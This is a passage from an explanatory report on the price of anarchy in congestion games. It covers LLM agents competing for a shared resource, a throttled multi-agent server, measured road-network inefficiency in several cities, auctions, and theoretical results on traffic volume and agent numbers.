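The language models had a small part in these results. They had 124 to 410 million parameters, and the oldest, GPT-2, dates from 2019. Levels 1 and 2 are calculations that involve no running model. At the other levels, a model saw only a list of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigned a probability to each possible next digit. Outside code, which knew the capacity, added up the probabilities of all digits within it to get x, the forecast chance that there would be room. The code then calculated

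chance of requesting = d · x + (1 − d) · (1 − x)

and tossed a coin with that probability. The number d is the agent's disposition. An agent with d = 1 follows the forecast, one with d = 0 does the opposite, and one with d = 1/2 makes a request half the time whatever the model predicts. Learning consisted of small random changes to d, and code also formed the groups.

This design explains much of the crossover. At levels 4 and 5, the seven dispositions were initially spaced evenly from 0 to 1, so they added up to 3.5. If all the models made the same forecast, the average demand would be 3.5 requests, whatever that forecast was. Demand would then usually fit within a capacity of four or more but often exceed a capacity of three or less. Even with capacity to spare, level 5 agents averaged only three to four requests, so they avoided overload partly by leaving capacity unused.

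Johnson also reports that some agents do well while the system fails. With a capacity of one, the level 5 agents that followed their forecasts won 84 per cent of the time, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds. Since an agent wins by not using an overloaded resource, these agents won at least three quarters of all rounds without using it.

For seven electric cars sharing two charging stations, Johnson recommends identical, cheap software. However, level 1 works because each car makes its own random choice, with odds set by someone who knows how many cars and stations there are. Identical software without this feature could behave like level 2.

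### Larger models and an overloaded equilibrium

Mori and Johnson ran a similar game with commercial models that made their own decisions. The prompts stated the number of agents and the capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 per cent. If each agent had decided by tossing a fair coin, they would have overloaded it in 31.25 per cent of rounds.

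But selfish agents would not keep tossing fair coins under these payoffs. Requesting wins if at most one of the other three makes a request, which happens half the time, whereas holding back wins only if all three do, which happens one time in eight. An agent would therefore gain by requesting more often. If all four make a request with the same probability p, they are at equilibrium when the two chances are equal:

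(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² = p³

The solution is p ≈ 0.65, which produces an overload in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models were close to the level expected from selfish agents that randomise, and only the larger ones clearly exceeded it. Even a permanent overload can be an equilibrium in this game. If exactly three agents make requests, all three lose, but any one of them that stopped would still lose because the overload would end. It is therefore impossible to tell from the overload figures alone whether the larger models failed to reach an equilibrium or settled into a bad one.

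Mori and Johnson warn that model size may not explain the gap, because their runs also differed in the personalities prompted in the agents and in how much randomness the researchers added. Personality descriptions of only one or two sentences had a large effect. With three agents and a capacity of one, cautious agents caused an overload in 25 per cent of rounds and optimistic ones in 89 per cent. Even agents told to do the opposite of the majority caused one in 70 per cent. A low overload rate can also hide long waits for some agents. Across all their experiments, the quarter of agents that made the fewest requests had a longest stretch without the resource that averaged 73.5 rounds.

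Communication may not solve the problem either. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* studied 20 agents that could message one another. According to Mori and Johnson, these agents formed social groups, and attendance fluctuated slightly above the threshold.

### Five services on one server

In the two-server experiment, any agent could have gained by leaving the crowd. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a shared server where the opposite is true. Five agents provide image, text, video, code and voice services. In each round, every agent requests between 2 and 8 units of computing power from a server that has 20. If the requests total more than 20, the server throttles everyone:

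power received = own request · (20/total requests)²

If all five agents request 4, they use the server fully. If all five request 8, the total is 40 and each receives only 2, but an agent that reduced its request to 4 would receive just 1.23. Within the permitted range, a larger request always brings an agent more power, whatever the others do. If agents care only about their own power, the only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to request 8, which delivers half of what the server could provide.

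The designer has to change either these agents' goals or the rule. Giving the agents different random numbers would not help, because they all have the same best choice. Huang and colleagues tried changing the goals through the prompt, a written counterpart to the social weights discussed earlier. Agents overloaded the server less when told to put avoiding throttling first, or when given both goals without a priority, than when told to put their own quality first. None of the three prompts eliminated throttling, even though the agents received a report on allocations and reductions after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and relied on others to cut back.

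The throttling rule fails because squaring is too weak a penalty for five agents. An agent that raises its request shares the resulting cut with the other four. If the server used the sixth power instead of the square, requests of 4 each would be an equilibrium, because an agent that raised its request to 5 would receive only 3.7. The penalty must get steeper as the number of agents grows. A cap of 4 units per agent would also prevent overload, but it would leave capacity idle whenever one service needed less than its share and another needed more.

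## Measurements of systems in use

To estimate the price of anarchy of a road network in use, an analyst divides the recorded total travel time by the calculated minimum, which depends on where everyone is going and how the delay on each road rises with traffic. This ratio can differ from the price of anarchy, which is defined at equilibrium, because real drivers may not be at one. If some drivers choose slow routes by mistake, their lost time also raises the ratio.

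### Commuters in Singapore

Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, found a way to avoid calculating the optimum. Their data came from 15,875 Singaporean students who carried sensors for up to four days. The sensors logged each student's position every 13 seconds, which was enough to identify the morning trip to school and whether the student went by car, bus or train. The researchers then asked Google's route planner how long the same trips would take without congestion. No planner can do better than empty roads, so

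price of anarchy ≤ recorded travel time ÷ travel time without congestion

This ratio was 1.34 overall, 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. The bound is loose because it includes all congestion, even the part no planner could remove. On Pigou's roads the bound would be infinite, since the narrow road takes no time when empty, although the price of anarchy there is 4/3.

An earlier version, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), put the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. The lower figure comes from dividing recorded travel times by the times for Google's fastest routes in rush-hour traffic, which shows only whether each driver picked a quick route given everyone else's choices. At Pigou's equilibrium every driver is already on a fastest route, so the same calculation would give 1 and miss the loss entirely. The journal version, *Routing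 Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2022), gives only an upper bound in its abstract and calls the measure the Free-flow Index.

The data also show that the traffic was stable, as about 94 per cent of the students who used the same means of transport every day also took the same route. It is less clear that the commuters were at an equilibrium, where nobody could have gained by switching. Compared with the fastest student from the same neighbourhood who left at about the same time, used the same type of transport and went to the same school, the others took 6 minutes longer on average, on trips of around 29 minutes. But some of them may have preferred a cheaper or more comfortable route, and neighbours up to 400 metres apart do not have identical trips.

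### The full calculation in Massachusetts

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, did calculate an optimum, for highways in Eastern Massachusetts. They had the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments for every minute of 2012, and worked in four steps:

1. They converted speeds into traffic flows with a formula that links the two.
2. They estimated how many trips between each pair of places would produce those flows.
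3. They looked for the delay curve that would bring the flows as close as possible to an equilibrium, and used it to refine the trip estimates.
4. They calculated the flows that would minimise total travel time for the same trips, and compared this total with the total for the observed flows.

For the afternoon peak in April 2012, the average ratio was about 1.5 on each of three overlapping networks, which had 8, 22 and 74 junctions. The ratio varied widely from day to day. On the network with 22 junctions, it was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others.

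Every step can introduce errors. Zhang and colleagues note that their speed-to-flow formula has limited accuracy. A mistake in the number of trips directly distorts the comparison. Suppose 1,000 drivers take Pigou's narrow road, and an analyst correctly measures their total travel time as 1,000 minutes but estimates that only 900 people are travelling. The optimum for 900 drivers is 650 minutes, so the analyst calculates a ratio of 1.54 instead of 1.33.

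The third step is partly circular, because it assumes that drivers are near an equilibrium. If they are choosing badly, the calculation will distort the delay curve so that their choices look sensible. The researchers also fitted the curve on the smallest network, which has 24 road links, and applied it to the other two. The method recovered the known delay curve well in a test on a model of Anaheim, California, but the test data came from a true equilibrium.

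The days with ratios above 2.2 are somewhat suspect. When delays rise with at most the fourth power of traffic, as in the standard formula for roads, the total travel time of a continuum of drivers at equilibrium is at most 2.15 times the optimum. On those days, either the fitted delay curve rose faster than the fourth power, or the recorded flows were not an equilibrium for the estimated trips.

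Finding the optimal routes for a large city can be infeasible if the analyst needs exact routes for whole vehicles. In *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing*, Antonov, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) tested fast planning methods on street maps of Prague, London, New York and Sydney. They compared each plan with the best one a solver found for the full map in 30 seconds. That plan may not be optimal, and if it isn't, treating it as the optimum would understate the price of anarchy.

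The ratio also depends on how much each user's time counts. Suppose a planner can cut a commuter's trip from 30 minutes to 20 by lengthening a lorry's trip from 30 minutes to 35. If all minutes count equally, the total falls from 60 to 55. If a lorry's minutes count double, the total stays at 90. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) examines this problem on a simplified road network of Zurich with 14,178 trips. The toll at which the network was least efficient depended on the assumption used to compare different groups' costs.

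### Ratios from computed equilibria

Most other city figures come from studies that computed both totals, so they show what selfish drivers would do on a real map rather than what drivers actually did. In *The Loss of Efficiency Caused by Agents’ Uncoordinated Routing in Transport Networks*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2014) used census data on where people live and work in three counties around San Francisco Bay, assigned the morning trips to the road map, and applied the standard delay formula. The ratio for San Francisco was 1.041. When the researchers scaled traffic up and down, the ratio peaked at 1.043 in Santa Clara and 1.033 in Alameda.

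A ratio of 1.041 still meant 1,073 extra hours of travel in San Francisco during one hour of the morning rush. Removing this loss would require large changes in traffic on only about 5 per cent of the city's road segments, mostly by moving traffic from highways to nearby main streets. The most congested roads did not need the largest reductions in traffic.

Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, estimated trips from mobile-phone records in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. They found that selfish routing causes 15 to 30 per cent of the time lost in congestion, which amounts to 2.1 minutes for the average commuter in Lisbon and 2.6 in Rio. Their model tended to overestimate travel times compared with an online map service, whose figures are also estimates.

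This share gives a rough idea of how far the Singapore bound may be from the actual price of anarchy. Car trips there averaged about 12 minutes without congestion, and a ratio of 1.86 means they took about 22 minutes with it. If selfish routing caused 15 to 30 per cent of the 10 lost minutes, as in the other cities, the price of anarchy for cars would be between about 1.07 and 1.16.

The newest ratios are also low. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) reports losses from 1 per cent in Anaheim to 4 per cent in Sioux Falls across five networks. The five include Eastern Massachusetts, where Zhang and colleagues had estimated a loss of about 50 per cent. The two studies used different methods and may also have used different traffic volumes. A ratio based on recorded flows rises if drivers make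 mistakes or if the flows do not match the estimated trips. Neither problem affects a ratio that compares two computed outcomes for the same trips, but that ratio still depends on the trip estimates. In San Francisco, for example, the peak ratio rose from 1.041 to 1.056 when Xu and colleagues replaced the census-based pattern of trips with a random one.

| Place | Actual traffic | Compared with | Ratio |
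|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, cars | Recorded trips | Empty roads | At most 1.86 |
| Singapore, public transport | Recorded trips | Trips without waiting | At most 1.18 |
| Eastern Massachusetts highways | Flows inferred from recorded speeds | Computed optimum | About 1.5 |
| San Francisco | Computed equilibrium | Computed optimum | 1.04 |
| Five networks, including Anaheim | Computed equilibrium | Computed optimum | 1.01 to 1.04 |

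*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Gastner and Jeong, 2007) is older but still often cited. It computed the price of anarchy for the main roads of Boston, London and New York, using assumed traffic volumes. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the ratio reached about 1.3. In October 2026, Antonov and colleagues cited this study and the Massachusetts one as the evidence on real road networks.

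The drivers in these studies are people, some of whom follow navigation software. The ratios do not separate those drivers from the rest, so they cannot show whether the software increases or reduces the loss.

### When the agents are programs

A road sensor can record how long a trip takes, but an advertising auction records only bids and payments, not what a slot was worth to each bidder. Monnot and colleagues describe two ways to address this problem. Nekipelov and others (2015) inferred advertisers' values from auction data by assuming that advertisers learn from experience and have little regret. Hoy and others (2015) developed tools to estimate the lowest efficiency of any auction that could have produced the recorded data.

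For example, suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 100 more clicks in a week for an extra $200, while a lower bid would have lost it 100 clicks and saved $150. If the advertiser has no regret about its bid, a click must be worth between $1.50 and $2 to it. With a range like this for every bidder, an analyst can calculate how much better the best allocation might have been.

This reasoning assumes that bidders maximise profit, but many automated bidders maximise value subject to a return target. In an earlier example, such a bidder used its savings from one slot to pay 1 for another slot that was worthless to it. An analyst who assumed profit maximisation would conclude that the slot was worth at least 1 to that bidder. The auction would look fully efficient, although it achieved only about half of the best possible welfare.

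For other kinds of software, waste may be much easier to record than the price of anarchy. Trading bots that compete for space on a blockchain leave a public record of fees and failed transactions. A failed transaction can take up space that someone else could have used, but fees are payments to another party, so they are not in themselves a loss to the group. To calculate a price of anarchy, an analyst would also need to know what each transaction was worth to its sender.

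The price of anarchy among congestion-control algorithms, which decide how fast a computer sends data, depends on how welfare is measured. Suppose two algorithms share a link, and one gets 90 per cent of it. If welfare is the total amount of data sent, any full link is optimal, so the ratio of actual to optimal welfare is 1 however uneven the split. If welfare is instead the sum of the square roots of the users' shares, it is 1.26 out of a possible 1.41, a ratio of 0.89. Logs of traffic and lost packets are therefore not enough on their own to calculate a price of anarchy.

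### Very light and very heavy traffic

Most of the ratios above are far below the worst-case limit of 2.15 for the standard delay formula. One reason is that the worst cases need a particular amount of traffic. On Pigou's roads, the ratio changes with the number of drivers as follows:

| Drivers | Total at equilibrium (min) | Lowest total (min) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 1.00 |
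| 750 | 562.5 | 500 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 | 1.33 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,750 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,750 | 1.03 |

With few drivers, everyone can use the narrow road without causing much delay, and a planner would send them there too. With many drivers, nearly all of them have to use the wide road, whether they or a planner choose the routes. From 1,000 drivers upwards, the avoidable loss stays at 250 minutes but shrinks as a share of the total.

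Computed ratios for real cities follow a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues found a ratio of 1.021 in San Francisco with half the actual traffic and 1.01 with twice as much. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) reports the same pattern for Boston, London and New York, with fluctuations at intermediate volumes.

Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and Scarsini proved in *On the Price of Anarchy of Highly Congested Nonatomic Network Games* (2016) that if a continuum of drivers share an origin and a destination, the price of anarchy approaches 1 in heavy traffic on any network where at least one route has a limit on its delay, like Pigou's wide road. At equilibrium nobody's delay exceeds that limit, and as traffic grows, a planner cannot keep the average delay much below it. On parallel roads, the ratio also approaches 1 in heavy traffic if all delays are affine. *When is selfish routing bad?*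 (2017) covers both light and heavy traffic, and networks with many origins and destinations. Later work extended the heavy-traffic result to all polynomial delays.

The result can fail if delays grow unevenly. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues consider two roads. One has a delay equal to its traffic. The other's delay is its traffic rounded up to the next power of two, so it rises in steps. Doubling the traffic on both roads doubles both delays, so the ratio repeats the same cycle between 1 and 1.2 each time total traffic doubles, however light or heavy the traffic. With larger steps, the peaks approach 4/3. The researchers also prove that the ratio can fail to settle at 1 even when delays are smooth and convex, and that for some delay functions its peaks have no upper limit.

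The theorems also assume that the roads stay the same while traffic grows. If the number of drivers on Pigou's roads rises to 10,000 but the narrow road becomes ten times as wide, the ratio is 4/3 again. A city that keeps adding capacity to match demand may therefore stay in the range where coordination helps most.

A road network can have a ratio near 1 in heavy traffic and still work badly. Monnot and colleagues warn that a city in complete gridlock could have a ratio of 1, because rerouting cannot help when every road is full. Reducing the number of cars might help a great deal, but the price of anarchy only compares ways of routing the same number of cars.

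### Routes that nobody would consider

The difference in travel time between the two routes in Pigou's example is also unrealistic. On empty roads, the narrow road takes no time and the wide one takes a minute, so the wide road is infinitely slower. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) returned to the Singapore data and found that close to 80 per cent of commuters used routes that, on empty roads, would take at most twice as long as the fastest one.

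They then calculated the worst case for drivers who consider only such routes. With affine delays and routes that share no roads, the limit falls from 1.33 to 1.14. Pigou's example reaches this limit if both roads take a minute longer. The narrow road then takes 1 + x/1000 minutes and the wide one always takes 2, so the drivers' total is 2,000 minutes when each chooses the quickest road for themselves and 1,750 minutes at best. With fourth-power delays, the limit falls from 2.15 to 1.37 for routes that share no roads and to 1.70 for networks in general. These limits may not hold for a city in which the other 20 per cent of drivers consider longer routes.

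### More agents on the same tasks

*A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (Wu, Möhring and colleagues, 2021) considers finitely many agents that must each send their whole load along one route. If all delays are polynomials of the same degree, the price of anarchy approaches 1 when total demand grows and the largest agent's share of it shrinks towards zero. Both changes are necessary. If a fixed amount of traffic on Pigou's roads is divided among ever smaller agents, the ratio stays at 4/3. If each agent in the three-agent game with a ratio of 5/2 doubles in size, all delays double and the ratio remains 5/2.

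The number of agents needed can be large. In Wu and colleagues' bound, the part of the loss that depends on the largest agent shrinks with the square root of that agent's share, so halving it requires cutting the share to a quarter. If agents randomise, the bound shrinks only with the sixth root, and halving it requires cutting the share to 1/64. When delay functions have different degrees, a shrinking share may not be enough, and the proof requires a fixed limit on the size of the largest agent. A fleet that makes up a third of all traffic and sends its vehicles along the same route would violate these conditions, even in a city with a million other drivers.

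Efficiency can also improve when agents share out tasks. In *Autonomy with structural task allocation games*, Valizadeh, Zhang and Mubin (2026) report that when agents each choose a sequence of linked tasks, the price of anarchy in some domains approaches 1 as the number of agents grows. They support this with experiments.

Suppose robots choose between a site worth 10 and a site worth 4, and robots at the same site split its value equally. Two robots both go to the better site, where each gets 5, so the team collects 10 out of a possible 14. With three robots, each would get only 3.33 there, so one goes to the other site and the team collects all 14.

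More robots help here because the number of sites stays the same. If a new pair of sites is added with every new pair of robots, the team always collects 10 out of every 14. Adding agents can even reduce efficiency if they differ in skill. In the earlier example, where an expert and novices wait in the same queue for valuable tasks, each extra novice makes the expert less likely to get the next task.
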